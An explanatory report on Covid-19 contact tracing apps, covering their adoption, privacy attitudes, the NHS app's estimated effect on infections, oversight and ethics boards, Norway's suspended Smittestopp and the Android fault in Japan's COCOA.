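Multiplying 22 per cent by itself assumes that users are scattered at random, but people tend to install what their friends and family install. *The impact of homophily on digital proximity tracing* (Burgio, Steinegger and colleagues, 2021) reports that about 20 per cent of the Swiss population used the app, and that around 70 per cent of users' contacts had it too. At those rates the app covered 14 per cent of all contacts (0.2 × 0.7), compared with 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) if users had been scattered at random.

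Burgio and colleagues modelled how much this helps. They made the generous assumption that an app user infected by another app user infects nobody else. T is the share of people with the app, and α measures mixing, from 0 when users meet only users to 1 when everyone mixes at random. If each infected person would infect R₀ others without the app, the number with it is:

R = (R₀ / 2) × [1 − αT + √((1 − αT)² + 4α²T(1 − T))]

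The Swiss figures correspond to T = 0.2 and α = 0.375, which gives a fall in R of about 5 per cent, compared with 3.4 per cent under random mixing. Clustering more than triples the contacts covered but increases the fall in R by only half, because the other 80 per cent of people still infect one another much as before.

The model also shows that users can be too clustered. If they met only each other, they would be well protected, but the virus would spread among everyone else as if the app did not exist. When adoption is below two-thirds, moderate clustering reduces R most. Above two-thirds, an even distribution of users is best, because they are common enough to break chains of infection between non-users. *Epidemic Spreading and Digital Contact Tracing* (2021) describes another model that also has a best level of clustering for each level of adoption. Active use was well below two-thirds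 in every country in the table, so clustering probably helped there, but most of the protection went to the communities that had already adopted the app.

### Support fell while installations held steady

Exley, Boadu and colleagues (2026), in *Characteristics Influencing Support for the National Health Service COVID-19 App*, surveyed smartphone users in England and Wales eight times between October 2020 and December 2021. They began with 2,023 people and added 1,198 more in July 2021 to replace those who had dropped out. Support for the app fell from 56 per cent at launch to 29 per cent by the end. The sharpest fall came in the first month, as England entered its second lockdown, when the share who completely supported the app dropped from 36 to 21 per cent.

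The share of smartphone users who had installed the app stayed at around half through the first year. Most people who ever installed it did so soon after launch, so most people had already decided whether to install it when evidence came out months later.

People who trusted the government to control Covid-19, and those who worried about the risk the disease posed to the country, were more likely to support the app throughout. Exley and colleagues think mistrust of the government's handling of the pandemic may explain the decline, but they also mention early faults in the app and the end of compulsory check-ins. The survey cannot separate these possible causes, and its question did not distinguish support for the NHS app from support for tracing apps in general.

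Horvath, Banducci and colleagues (2022), in *Adoption and continued use of mobile contact tracing technology*, followed 2,500 adults in England. In November 2020, 41 per cent said they were using the app. The app was active on the phones of only 29 per cent of over-16s the following month, so some respondents were probably overstating their use. By March 2021, 12 per cent of the users had stopped and 7 per cent of the others had started. Trust in the government predicted who joined later, but not who joined at the outset. Users who felt they lacked clear evidence that the app worked were more likely to stop using it.

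### Did privacy fears decide adoption?

Experts and politicians mostly blamed low uptake on worries about privacy, and some surveys support them. In Horvath's study, concern about privacy was among the strongest predictors of not installing the app, along with the views of friends and family. Privacy was also the main reason members of Exley's panel gave for not downloading it. In the United States, 47 per cent of 3,109 people without an app cited privacy and 46 per cent did not trust the government with their data, according to *Drivers of downloading and reasons for not downloading COVID-19 contact tracing*. Respondents could choose more than one reason.

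But too few people refused over privacy to account for most of the shortfall. *Belief of having had unconfirmed Covid-19 infection reduces willingness to participate* reports that, before the NHS app's launch, 60 per cent of 12,434 people in a UK survey were willing to take part, 22.5 per cent were unsure and about 17 per cent said no. Two-thirds of those who said no, or about 12 per cent of the whole sample, gave privacy as the reason. Active use then settled at around 30 per cent of eligible people. Many of those who had been willing must therefore have either never joined or dropped out.

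In surveys elsewhere in Europe, people gave doubts about usefulness more often than privacy as a reason for not using an app. *Drivers of Acceptance of COVID-19 Proximity Tracing Apps in Switzerland* reports that, among 808 Swiss people who did not use their country's app, 37 per cent saw no use in it and 22 per cent cited privacy. The figures were closer in Belgium, where 31 per cent cited a lack of advantages and 29 per cent cited privacy, according to *Reasons for Nonuse, Discontinuation of Use, and Acceptance of Additional Functionalities*. Finns who removed their app mostly said that it did not help control the pandemic or benefit them, and the next most common complaint was battery life.

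People's behaviour also suggests that privacy was not the deciding factor in whether they used the apps. In Australia 62 per cent of people said they always checked in at venues, on paper or by phone, and another 26 per cent mostly did, although state governments held the records. The country's Bluetooth app, COVIDSafe, stayed at 28 per cent. By the end, France's centralised app had more than twice the share of the population that Switzerland's decentralised app had. Check-in rules and Covid certificates partly explain these differences, so the differences do not prove that Australians or the French were relaxed about their data, but they do suggest that many people will accept a loss of privacy when they get something for it or have little choice.

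The app's private design also reassured fewer people than its makers had hoped. Horvath and colleagues asked people who could see the NHS app's data. Non-users were much more likely than users to name the police or broadband companies, neither of which had access. About 40 per cent of users wrongly believed that the app collected their exact location, but used it anyway. Masel and colleagues suggest that trust predicts adoption better than privacy does, and that decentralised systems may even reduce trust because they are hard to understand. The surveys fit the first claim better than the second, which none of them tested. Certifying the app's privacy would have addressed one common objection, but many people also wanted to know whether the app worked, which no certifier could have established at launch.

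### Phones, jobs and communities

Some people could not install an app even if they wanted to. Blom, Wenz and colleagues (2021), in *Barriers to the Large-Scale Adoption of a COVID-19 Contact Tracing App*, surveyed 3,276 German adults the week their app launched, using a panel recruited by random sampling. They estimate that 81 per cent of people aged 18 to 77 had the device and ability to install it, but only 35 per cent were also willing. In England, 36 per cent of the non-users in Horvath's study said they had no suitable device. Older phones such as the iPhone 6 could not run the app, though some respondents may have been wrong about their phones. Singapore avoided much of this problem with its tokens, which covered about 20 per cent of the population who could not otherwise have taken part.

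Some people did not install an app even though they had a suitable phone and good reason to fear infection. Of 298 German cancer outpatients, 36 per cent had installed the national app, according to *Health-Related Internet Use Among Outpatients Undergoing Cancer Treatment During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. Of those without it, 51 per cent saw no benefit, 28 per cent had technical problems and 15 per cent had never heard of it.

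National averages also hid differences between communities. In Canada, the share of people using the app ranged from 6.5 per cent in Saskatchewan to 22.8 per cent in Newfoundland and Labrador. In Finland, graduates were a third more likely to use the app than people with only basic schooling, and unemployed people were a quarter less likely to use it than employees. *One year of digital contact tracing* (Al-Haboubi, Exley and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey of people from six of the largest minority ethnic groups in England and Wales. Their institution, the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, reported that the Indian group was the only one in which more than half had installed the app. The researchers suggested lower trust in government as one reason.

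These gaps mattered because, as Masel and colleagues point out, an app needs users among the people most likely to catch the virus. During lockdowns, these people were often essential workers. Horvath and colleagues found that in November 2020, people in England who were not working from home were less likely to have the app than those who were.

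## Did the apps reduce infections, and how was that measured?

Nobody can count infections that did not happen. If someone receives a warning, stays at home and infects no one, no hospital or laboratory has a record of the people they would have infected. Researchers must therefore estimate how the epidemic would have gone without the app.

The Isle of Wight trial in May 2020 showed how hard it is to measure an app's effect on infections. The island's epidemic eased markedly after the first NHS app arrived, but the government had introduced the app together with a new programme of testing and manual tracing. Kendall and colleagues note that there were no data to separate their effects.

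### Two estimates for the NHS app's first three months

Wymant, Ferretti and colleagues (2021), in *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App*, used two methods to estimate how many cases the second NHS app had averted between its launch in September 2020 and the end of that year. One was a model that multiplies five quantities:

1. the number of warnings
2. the share of warned people who are infected
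3. the share of their infectious period still to come
4. how far they reduce risky contacts because of the warning
5. the number of cases in the chain of infection that each would have started

Suppose the app warns 1,000 people and 60 of them are infected. If half of their infectious period remains and they cut their risky contacts by 60 per cent, the warnings prevent as much transmission as isolating 18 people for their whole infectious period (60 × 0.5 × 0.6). If each of those 18 would have started a chain of eight cases, the app averts 144 cases.

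The app's own data gave good figures for the first two quantities. The app sent about 1.7 million warnings in the period, and about 6 per cent of the people warned reported a positive test while they were meant to be isolating or in the two weeks after. The rate for close contacts whom human tracers reached was similar, at 6.9 per cent. So the app warned roughly 100,000 infected people, and the model's central estimate is that these warnings averted 284,000 cases, with a range of 108,000 to 450,000. Since 1,892,000 cases occurred, the central estimate means the app reduced the total by 13 per cent (284,000 out of 2,176,000).

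That is nearly three cases averted for every infected person warned, so much of the total must come from infections further down the chain, which nobody observed. The estimate also depends on how people behaved after a warning, which is uncertain. In one set of British surveys, only 11 per cent of people in quarantine reported following the rules properly, although 65 per cent had intended to. Other surveys put the figure above 80 per cent. Wymant and colleagues chose a middle value, assuming that quarantine prevented 61 per cent of the transmission it could have prevented. The estimate is proportional to this number. If 11 per cent of people had isolated perfectly and everyone else had ignored the warning, it would drop from 284,000 to about 51,000. That is too pessimistic, because people who partly follow the rules still infect fewer others, but it is well below the published range.

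The other method needed no assumption about behaviour. Wymant and colleagues compared case numbers across the 338 local authority areas of England and Wales, to see whether areas with more app users had fewer cases. In the middle half of these areas, between 24 and 32 per cent of people used the app. The comparison could mislead because the areas differed in other ways. App use was higher in rural and less poor areas, and people who install a tracing app may also be more careful about masks and distance.

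The researchers found that case numbers before the launch were already associated with later app use, which the app could not have caused. To remove this false association, they compared only neighbouring areas that had similar case numbers before the launch. After the launch, the areas with more users still had fewer cases. This method gave an estimate of 594,000 cases averted by the app (317,000 to 914,000), a reduction of 24 per cent. Each extra percentage point of app use was associated with 2.3 per cent fewer cases, compared with 0.8 per cent in the model.

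The comparison depends on how well the areas were matched. If people in high-use areas also became more cautious than their neighbours during the autumn, the method would count the effect of their caution as an effect of the app. Kendall and colleagues later reported that missing and duplicated data had also distorted the usage figures until 17 December, when the count of active users settled at about 13.5 million, well below the 16.5 million in the earlier paper. If the errors were similar everywhere, the comparison between areas still holds, but the estimated benefit per percentage point of app use changes.

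The model, however, leaves out any benefit that did not come from a warning, such as users keeping further away from others because they knew the app was measuring distance, which some may have done. Wymant and colleagues thought the true effect most likely lay between their two estimates.

### The change of 29 October 2020

A wrong setting had held back the NHS app's warnings since its launch. After a review, the developers fixed it on 29 October by releasing version 3.9 with a lower risk threshold. The number of warnings for each infected user who reported a result rose to 2.9 times its previous level. According to Kendall and colleagues, the estimated effect on infections rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8.

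The best evidence that the NHS app reduced infections comes from a change to a hidden setting, which was not planned as an experiment. After the change, the gap in cases between high-use and low-use areas widened by nearly as much as the number of warnings had grown. If the app had done nothing, and high-use areas had fewer cases only because their residents were careful, the gap should have stayed much the same, because changing a hidden setting would not have made those residents more careful. It makes sense that the effect rose slightly less than the warnings if the extra warnings went to people with slightly less risky contacts.

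Only the comparison between areas provides evidence that the extra warnings after 29 October reduced infections. The model takes the number of warnings as an input, so it would have shown a larger effect after that date even if nobody had acted on the extra warnings.

The experiment still had flaws. Every area received the new version at about the same time, so no area kept the old setting for comparison. England entered a national lockdown a week later, and in December the more infectious Alpha variant spread across the country. If people in more careful areas also followed the lockdown more closely, the gap could have widened without the app. Comparing neighbouring areas with similar histories reduces this risk but cannot remove it. The developers had also improved the way the app calculated risk, so the study cannot show how much of the gain came from the threshold alone.

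### A million cases in the first year

Kendall and colleagues extended the estimate to cover the app's first year, to September 2021. The app sent about 7 million warnings in that year, just over three for each positive result that users reported. They estimated that the app averted about 1 million cases (450,000 to 1.4 million), 44,000 hospital cases (20,000 to 60,000) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000).

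These figures come only from the five-part model. The researchers could not repeat the comparison between areas because people travelled more once restrictions eased in spring 2021, and vaccination and past infection had given areas different levels of immunity. The estimate for the year therefore lacks the independent check that the estimate for the first three months had.

The estimate also depends on the same assumption about behaviour. Kendall and colleagues assumed that warned users reduced their risky contacts by 60 per cent until 17 May 2021, and by 40 per cent after that, when the Delta variant was spreading and public attitudes were changing. They also tried lower and higher values, 38 and 82 per cent for the first period and 20 and 60 per cent for the second. The published range of 450,000 to 1.4 million comes from varying these values. It is not a statistical margin of error, so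 nobody can say how likely it is to contain the true figure.

The estimate of deaths averted is less direct than the estimate of cases averted. The researchers multiplied averted cases by the share of recorded cases that ended in death, which was 1.9 per cent in the Alpha wave and 0.2 per cent in the Delta wave. A case averted in January 2021 therefore counts as nearly ten times as many deaths averted as one in July. The calculation treats app users, and everyone they would have infected, as typical of the whole population. This is doubtful for short chains of infection, since people tend to infect others like themselves.

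Some of the model's choices make the app look less useful than it was. Not every infected person takes a test, so the share of warned people who tested positive is a minimum for the share who were infected. Kendall and colleagues also gave the app no credit for anything users did after learning of the risk in another way, such as falling ill. However, they assumed that every other rule and habit would have stayed the same without the app, which tends to make it look better at preventing infections. Governments tightened restrictions when cases rose, so a faster epidemic might have brought an earlier lockdown. Part of the app's benefit might then have been a lighter lockdown instead of fewer infections, and the model cannot separate the two.

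There is firmer evidence that the app warned the right people. On most days of the year, the odds of reporting a positive test were more than three times as high for users who had recently received a warning as for other users. The ratio ranged from 2.4 to 77, peaking in May 2021, when the virus was rare and a warning was therefore a much stronger sign of risk. It fell during the "pingdemic" that summer, mostly because infections had become common among all users. Some warned users may also have deleted the app before they tested positive.

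But finding infected people does not prove that infections fell, because a warning helps only if the person acts on it. At least four in five people warned in the first three months did not have the virus, if 6 per cent tested positive and true infections were at most three times the number recorded. The studies did not count the days these uninfected people spent at home or the wages they lost. Kendall and colleagues call digital tracing "relatively low cost" but say that the limits of their estimates make a cost-benefit analysis difficult.

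The researchers had ties to the app. Several worked at the University of Oxford, where earlier modelling had supported the use of such apps, or at the Alan Turing Institute, which had helped to develop the October update. The team for the first-year study included the UK Health Security Agency, which ran the app and controls access to its data. These ties do not make the results wrong, and few others could have obtained the data, but a certifier would want someone without a stake in the app to repeat the analysis.

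### Did the app reach people whom human tracers missed?

An app adds little if it warns only people who already know they are at risk. Wymant and colleagues found that the NHS app warned more than four people for each infected user who agreed to share the result, while human tracers reached 1.8 contacts per case. They expected that more of the app's contacts lived outside the infected person's home and were therefore less likely to hear from that person directly. Their results also held after they adjusted for the quality of manual tracing in each area.

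The app also coped better than human tracers when infections surged. It usually sent a warning within four hours of a reported result, however many results came in, while human tracers reached fewer contacts per case because there were only so many of them. The app's records were anonymous, so Kendall and colleagues could not count the people reached by both the app and the tracers, and the model uses a plausible guess instead.

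Spanish and Swiss researchers also tested their countries' apps in 2020. The Spanish team ran a controlled experiment, and Wymant and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that the apps worked at a technical level. A later study in Zurich found that people who received a warning from the Swiss app went into quarantine earlier. Earlier quarantine should prevent infections, but this finding does not show how many. People who respond to an app's warning may also be quicker to isolate even without one.

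### Canada and other countries

Canada had fewer users and far less data. Sun and colleagues applied the British model to the COVID Alert app in six provinces between March and July 2021. They estimated that the app averted between 6,284 and 10,894 infections, equal to 1.6 to 2.9 per cent of the cases recorded there, and between 57 and 101 deaths.

Of these inputs, only the number of warnings, about 70,000, came from the app. The app's privacy design hid what happened to warned users, so Sun and colleagues borrowed values from studies of the British app and of one in the US state of Washington. They assumed that 5 or 6 per cent of warned people were infected, that a warning came in time to prevent about half of their transmission, and that quarantine was 45 or 65 per cent effective. The Canadian result cannot confirm the British one because the calculation assumes that much of the British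 result is correct.

The results for single provinces are weaker still. Newfoundland and Labrador had the highest share of app users and, on the upper estimate, 298 averted cases against 439 recorded ones. Sun and colleagues treat this ratio of 68 per cent as a sign of what an app can do when enough people use it. As a share of the cases expected without the app, which is how the British figures are calculated, the reduction is 40 per cent (298 out of 737). The province sent only 564 warnings, so on the model's assumptions about 30 infected people received one. The estimate of 298 averted cases therefore requires that each person whose transmission was completely stopped would otherwise have started a chain of about 27 cases. The corresponding figure for Ontario is about seven.

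Sun and colleagues found that provinces with more app users sent more warnings for each case. Their model then converts warnings into averted infections at a rate they chose. They argue that the link between app use and averted cases comes from the underlying data, not from their assumptions, but the data link app use only to warnings. They did not compare infections in provinces with many and few users, as Wymant and colleagues did for British districts.

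Of the eight other apps that Sun and colleagues examined, only three had published estimates of infections averted. The table sets them beside Canada's.

| App | Period | Infections averted | Share of all cases recorded by July 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (NHS app) | October to December 2020 | 284,000–594,000 | 4.9–10.3% |
| Netherlands | October 2020 to May 2021 | 45,088 | 2.4% |
| Washington state | December 2020 to April 2021 | 8,547 | 1.8% |
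| Canada | March to July 2021 | 6,284–10,894 | 0.4–0.8% |

The last column divides by every case since the pandemic began, so an app looks worse if researchers studied it only briefly. This is why the British figure is so far below 13 to 24 per cent. The UK total also includes Scotland and Northern Ireland, where people used other apps.

For countries without such estimates, the number of warnings puts a rough upper limit on what an app could have achieved. France's TousAntiCovid had 25 million downloads by July 2021, more than the NHS app had at the end of 2020, but it had sent only about 200,000 warnings. The NHS app sent 1.7 million in just over three months. If 6 per cent of the people warned in France were infected, the app reached about 12,000 infected people in a country that had recorded some 6 million cases. Italy's app had sent only about 101,000 warnings. Neither app's warnings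 alone could have changed the course of a national epidemic, even if everyone had obeyed them.

### What the systematic reviews found

A systematic review gathers all the studies on a question by a set method and judges their quality. Earlier reviews of contact tracing for Covid-19 often included modelling studies or mixed tracing with other measures. Nunns, Febrey and colleagues (2026) used stricter criteria in *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases*. They searched six databases in late 2024 for studies that compared contact tracing with no tracing, or one form of tracing with another, and excluded modelling studies. These criteria ruled out the estimates for the NHS app's first year and for Canada.

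The reviewers found 86 studies and prioritised the 55 that had a comparison group observed over the same period. Of these, 35 concerned sexually transmitted infections such as HIV and chlamydia, 15 concerned tuberculosis, and only five concerned Covid-19. The reviewers scored each study on up to six criteria, including its design, how it handled other influences, and whether participants and researchers were kept unaware of who was in which group (blinding). They rated a study weak overall if it had two or more weak scores. Of the 55 studies, they rated 28 weak, 18 moderate and nine strong.

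Studies scored worst on blinding. Blinding is hard in contact tracing because people generally know whether a tracer has called them, so a weak rating does not make a study worthless. But the results were also inconsistent. For most outcomes, Nunns and colleagues found no difference between contact tracing and the comparison. The clearest benefit was in tuberculosis, where six of seven studies that measured prevalence found a decrease. Tuberculosis programmes relied on home visits and usually ran for months, so we can infer little from them about an app that sends a message to a stranger.

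Only one of the five Covid-19 studies tested an app. It was a 23-week cluster randomised trial in Cameroon, meaning that the researchers randomised groups of people rather than individuals. People registered with a smartphone app, and when one of them tested positive, the app sent the details to a tracing unit. Staff interviewed the person, and the system then texted the contacts. The comparison group had ordinary manual tracing. The trial, which Nunns and colleagues rated strong, found no difference in the number of cases detected.

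That result does not contradict the British studies, because the Cameroonian app did not use Bluetooth to find contacts that people could not name, which was the main advantage claimed for the NHS app. The trial compared a faster way of sending messages with an older one, and counted cases found rather than infections prevented. The result is evidence that digitising manual tracing does not by itself find more infected people.

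Two of the other four studies examined an accident in England, when a technical fault left about 16,000 positive cases out of the national tracing system and tracers reached their contacts late. One study found that areas with more delayed cases went on to have more infections and deaths. The other found that contacts traced late were slightly more likely to go to hospital (odds ratio 1.1), but found no difference in cases detected or deaths. If speed matters as much as the first result suggests, an app that sends warnings within hours has an advantage. But the two studies reached different conclusions about the same event, and Nunns and colleagues rated one moderate and the other weak.

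Of the remaining two studies, the Portuguese one found that a standard tracing programme made no difference to the number of cases detected. In the Belgian one, tracers looked further back than the usual two days before a patient fell ill or took a test, and found 42 per cent more cases among contacts. None of the five studies measured unintended consequences, such as healthy people losing income because of a false alarm.

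### The Inquiry's findings

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published by the UK government on 19 November 2026, examined the systems that all four UK nations used between January 2020 and June 2022. The independent Inquiry found that the country had been unprepared to test and trace people on a large scale and that the measures were costly, as Hits Radio's *UK Covid Inquiry* reported that day. It also found accessibility problems with the apps, especially for people who lacked the devices or skills to use digital services.

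The Inquiry also concluded that people told to isolate had too little financial and practical support. This matters for the estimates for the NHS app because their least certain assumption is how much people changed their behaviour after a warning. A worker who would lose a week's pay by staying at home has good reason to ignore a warning that no one else can see. In 2021, Wymant and colleagues had similarly named material support for people in isolation, along with higher app use, as the surest way to make the programme more effective. The Inquiry's nine recommendations include better data collection and local plans for supporting people. It also called for a UK-wide tracing system with reliable financial support.

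### Could a government have run a large trial?

Nunns and colleagues found no randomised trial of a national Bluetooth app in their search. This is partly because of how the apps work. Drug trials can randomise individual patients because a drug mainly helps the person who takes it, but an app's warning mainly helps other people, since the person who receives it may already be infected. A trial that randomised individual users would miss most of the benefit because it would not record infections among those other people. Researchers would have to randomise whole towns or districts and compare the number of infections in each.

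Governments also had reasons not to withhold an app from half of the country. Restricting it to some districts would have made it less useful even there, since residents who travelled would have met people without it. Ministers who had presented an app as urgent would have found it awkward to explain why half of the public could not have it. Travel and local restrictions that changed every few weeks would also have made the districts harder to compare.

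Canada's rollout of COVID Alert came close to being a trial by accident. Ontario introduced the app in July 2020, and eight other provinces and territories joined between September and November. Researchers sometimes stagger a start like this on purpose, choosing at random which places go first so that those still waiting serve as a comparison. Canada's order was not random, and nine places are too few for a precise answer. A bigger problem was that many of the statistics Sun and colleagues needed became available only after an update in February 2021, when all nine had already had the app for months.

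A trial of the warning threshold would have avoided most of these objections. Everyone in England and Wales could have had the NHS app from the first day, with a lower threshold in some districts than in others. Nobody yet knew which threshold was better, so the trial would not have knowingly disadvantaged either group. Users could not see the setting, so the trial would have been blind, and blinding was the weakest point of other contact tracing studies. The app could have chosen the setting from the first part of the postcode, which users had already entered. Researchers would not have needed anyone's personal data, because the government already published case numbers for each local authority.

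Such a trial might still have been too small to detect a modest effect, because case numbers varied widely between areas for many other reasons. But Wymant and colleagues found a difference across the same 338 areas even without random assignment. The chance to run the trial ended on 29 October 2020, when the developers released the lower threshold to all of England and Wales at once.

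## Who checked the apps before and after release?

None of the many checks on the NHS app before launch caught the wrong setting that held back its warnings for five weeks. *Witness Statement of Simon Thompson* (2025), which the app's former managing director wrote for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, mentions several of these checks. The table lists the main kinds of check on contact tracing apps in Europe, with most examples taken from the NHS app.

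| Check | Who did it | Standard | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection impact assessment | The health body releasing the app | Data protection law | None, since the body assessed itself |
| Supervision by a regulator | National data protection authority | Data protection law | Could ban the use of data |
| Ethics review | Advisory board | Six agreed principles | None |
| In-house approval | A team inside the NHS app organisation | Ethics, equality, accessibility, clinical and data rules | Yes, for every feature |
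| Published source code | Anyone who chose to read it | None | None |
| CE mark | Normally the maker, for low-risk devices | Medical device law | Yes, in law |
| Access to Exposure Notification | Apple and Google | Their own conditions | Yes, for apps that used it |

### Checks before release

EU law requires an organisation to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that could put people at high risk. The assessment must describe the plan, explain why using the data is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and how the organisation will reduce them. It is only useful if it is done early enough to change the design. Norway's public health institute finished its assessment on 13 April 2020, three days before it released its first app, Smittestopp. According to *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* (2021), a study of the Norwegian apps,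 the document mainly described how the app would work. It dealt with human rights in a short passage asserting that the benefits to society outweighed the right to private life.

In April 2020, the European Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national data protection authorities, also advised European governments to use Bluetooth instead of location data, to keep apps voluntary and to base them on national health law. The guidance was not binding. Norway's app collected GPS locations anyway, and the health minister told journalists that it complied with the EU guidelines.

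On 5 June 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote to NHSX about the first NHS app. One problem Thompson mentions is that users could not fully exercise their legal rights, such as asking to see the data held about them. The switch to Apple and Google's system removed this problem along with the central database, and the ICO then supported the new app. In *Mobile Phone Apps Become Medical Devices*, a talk about building the app, Emmerich (2021) called this "ICO approval", but the ICO had not certified the app.

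Emmerich also lists staff from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's security agency, as part of the development team. That gave them good access to the system, but it made them colleagues of the people whose work they were checking. The team published the app's source code. It also tested the app against WCAG 2.1, a standard for making software usable by disabled people, and the app met the middle level.

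The NHS app also carried a CE mark, the EU equivalent of the UKCA mark, because its symptom checker and test functions made it a Class I medical device. Emmerich credits the mark to the regulator, but it was probably based on the maker's own declaration, as is usual for that class, and not on a certificate. The mark was also weak evidence that the app would warn the right people, since contact tracing was not what made it a medical device. Formal certificates and trust labels for contact tracing apps seem to have been rare.

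A certificate would also have gone out of date quickly. The NHS app's developers spent a week refining each set of changes, a week building and testing it, and a week on assurance. They overlapped these cycles to release a new version every week.

### An ethics board that could only advise

Ethical oversight was part of the case for contact tracing apps from the beginning. *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, an early proposal for one, called for an algorithm that outsiders could audit, evaluation built into the programme, and a transparent advisory board that included members of the public.

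NHSX set up an ethics advisory board, which first met on 2 April 2020. The board agreed six principles: value, impact, security and privacy, accountability, transparency and control. The impact principle required good reason to believe that the app would help to control the outbreak, so the board had a duty to ask whether the app worked.

Samuel and Lucivero (2021), in *Bringing ethics into governance*, interviewed eight people who had developed, governed or advised on the app, including board members. Interviewees credited the board with several changes. It pointed out a problem the developers had missed with letting users trigger warnings by reporting their own symptoms. Along with others, it pressed for the app to become part of the wider test and trace programme. It also helped the developers resist requests to collect users' locations, ages, ethnicity and existing illnesses.

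But the board could not stop a release. One interviewee said "the only power the advisory board members had was really to quit", and some members threatened to do so. The board never received the detailed technical data it had requested from the tests and the trial, so it had little basis for applying its own impact principle. One interviewee also described being misled by the developers, who said that a problem with phones was solved, though someone later admitted that it was not.

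Interviewees also complained that ministers and officials bypassed agreed procedures. There was a plan for judging a field test that compared the NHSX app with the Apple and Google version, but one interviewee said the results went straight to Dido Harding and Matt Hancock, who announced a figure on television before anyone had followed the plan. Another said the decision to switch systems was made without the usual formal submission setting out the arguments and risks. But Thompson told the Inquiry that on 15 June, three days before Hancock's decision, he and Matthew Gould sent a submission recommending the switch, and he supplied the document as evidence. The interviewee may not have seen it.

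Samuel and Lucivero's study is small, since most of the 26 people they approached did not take part. They interviewed people between June and August 2020, when some of the original team had just lost control of the project and felt pushed aside, which may have made their accounts harsher. The complaint about missing test data has firmer support because the board also made it in its final report.

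The board held its last weekly meeting on 18 June, the day Hancock announced the switch and more than three months before the new app's national launch. For the new app, a team called Approve It handled ethics, equality, accessibility, clinical approval and data rules. Thompson describes it as the final judge of whether any feature could be released. Approve It had the power that the board had lacked, but its members worked for the organisation trying to launch the app.

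### Norway's regulator asks about benefit

The strongest outside check on any of these apps took place in Norway, after release. Smittestopp, launched on 16 April 2020, recorded users' locations by GPS and their contacts by Bluetooth, and uploaded both to a central store every 20 minutes. It kept the data for 30 days, although contact tracing needed only the last 14. The institute also planned to use the data to study how the population moved, and users could not agree to one purpose without the other.

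People downloaded the app about 1.5 million times. It was no use to most of them, because the institute was testing the warnings in only three municipalities, but the app still collected data from users in the other 353. In three weeks the institute gathered 9 billion GPS positions. It used none of them, because it had not finished the system for anonymising and analysing them.

Several groups objected to the app, but only the data protection authority could order the institute to stop. An expert group appointed by the health ministry to examine the source code recommended changes to security and data protection, and Parliament decided in June that users must be able to choose the two purposes separately. Amnesty International gave the authorities a technical analysis on 2 June. Its *Norway* (2020) reports that the analysis found the app to be among the most alarming for privacy of those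 it had examined.

In mid-June the authority told the institute that it intended to temporarily ban the app from using personal data. The EDPB's *Temporary suspension of the Norwegian Covid-19 contact tracing app* (2020) gives the reasons. The authority's director-general, Bjørn Erik Thon, said that "the legality of Smittestopp hinges on its public benefit". Only about 14 per cent of people aged 16 and over were using the app, and infections were so rare that the institute could not confirm that the warnings reached the right people. The authority also saw no good reason to use GPS for contact tracing. Its decision to stop the app rested partly on the EDPB's advice that location data was unnecessary, which the Norwegian government had been free to ignore in April.

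The institute announced on 15 June that it would stop collecting data and delete what it had. Its director-general, Camilla Stoltenberg, disagreed with the authority, arguing in the Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *NIPH stops collection of personal data in Smittestopp* (2020) that the decision would leave Norway less prepared for new outbreaks. She also said that the low number of cases had made the app hard to test. Her objection has some force, because a tool meant for the next wave will show little benefit in a lull, and a regulator that demands proof of benefit then may block it just before people need it. But the institute did not need infected people to test whether phones detected contacts, as Leith and Farrell showed with volunteers on a Dublin bus. It also did not need data from 353 municipalities where nobody could receive a warning. The authority confirmed the ban that summer,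 and the health authorities officially cancelled the app in September.

Before Norway suspended its app, Lithuania had banned one. Global Data Review's *Norway suspends tracing app amid proportionality concerns* reports that Lithuania's data protection authority did so in late May, citing a lack of accountability at the health ministry.

Norway released a new app, also called Smittestopp, on 21 December 2020. It used Apple and Google's system and code from the Danish app, and the institute invited outside experts and activists to help develop it. The data protection authority called it more privacy friendly but did not formally approve it. By the autumn of 2021, 5,664 people had used it to warn others, equal to 2.7 per cent of the 210,239 registered infections, a total that includes people without the app. Nobody knew how many warnings users had received, so the app's benefit was harder to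 judge than its predecessor's. *COVID-19 Tracing Apps as a Legal Problem* calls it "harmless, but probably useless" and blames a very strict interpretation of privacy by design.

### Japan's app stops warning Android users

Japan's app, COCOA, had the opposite problem from Norway's. Its design protected privacy, but for more than four months it failed to warn any Android users. People had downloaded it almost 25 million times by the time the fault became public, according to *Japan's COVID-19 app failed to pass on some contact warnings*. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare interviewed 33 people for its inquiry into the fault, *接触確認アプリ「COCOA」の不具合の発生経緯の調査と再発防止の検討について* (2021).

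The ministry released COCOA on 19 June 2020. At first it sent too many warnings, because any contact with an infected user could trigger one, even three minutes within a metre. Health centres could not cope with the people asking for tests. On 28 September the ministry released an Android update that was supposed to limit warnings to close contacts. The phone would now calculate a score and give a warning only if the score was above 21:

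score = transmission risk × duration × days since contact × signal strength

Japan had decided not to use transmission risk, so the developers left that setting at its default of 0, expecting phones to convert it to 7. iPhones did, but Android phones converted it to 1. As a result, the product of the other three values had to exceed 3 to trigger a warning on an iPhone, but 21 on an Android phone. Japan's settings made a product above 21 impossible, so Android phones, an estimated 31 per cent of the phones using COCOA, could not give warnings.

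A technical adviser to the ministry checked the changed code line by line and approved the release. The check did not reveal the problem because the developers had misunderstood software written by Apple and Google. A test of the whole process, from registering a positive result to the warning on another phone, would have revealed it, but the developers had not yet built test versions of the systems COCOA relied on. The main contractor warned that releasing the update in that state was risky, but it was released anyway because of the pressure on health centres.

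The test system was ready on 12 October, and the developers tested the whole process on it. But to save time, they lowered the warning threshold from 21 to 1 so that warnings would be easy to trigger. At that setting, an Android phone would probably have given a warning despite the fault, so the test did not reveal it. Nobody repeated the test with the real threshold.

The ministry also misread the evidence from users. One official knew that warnings had fallen, but thought this meant the update was working, since it was meant to reduce them. Complaints did not help either, because people call a helpline about unnecessary warnings but do not know when they have missed one they should have received.

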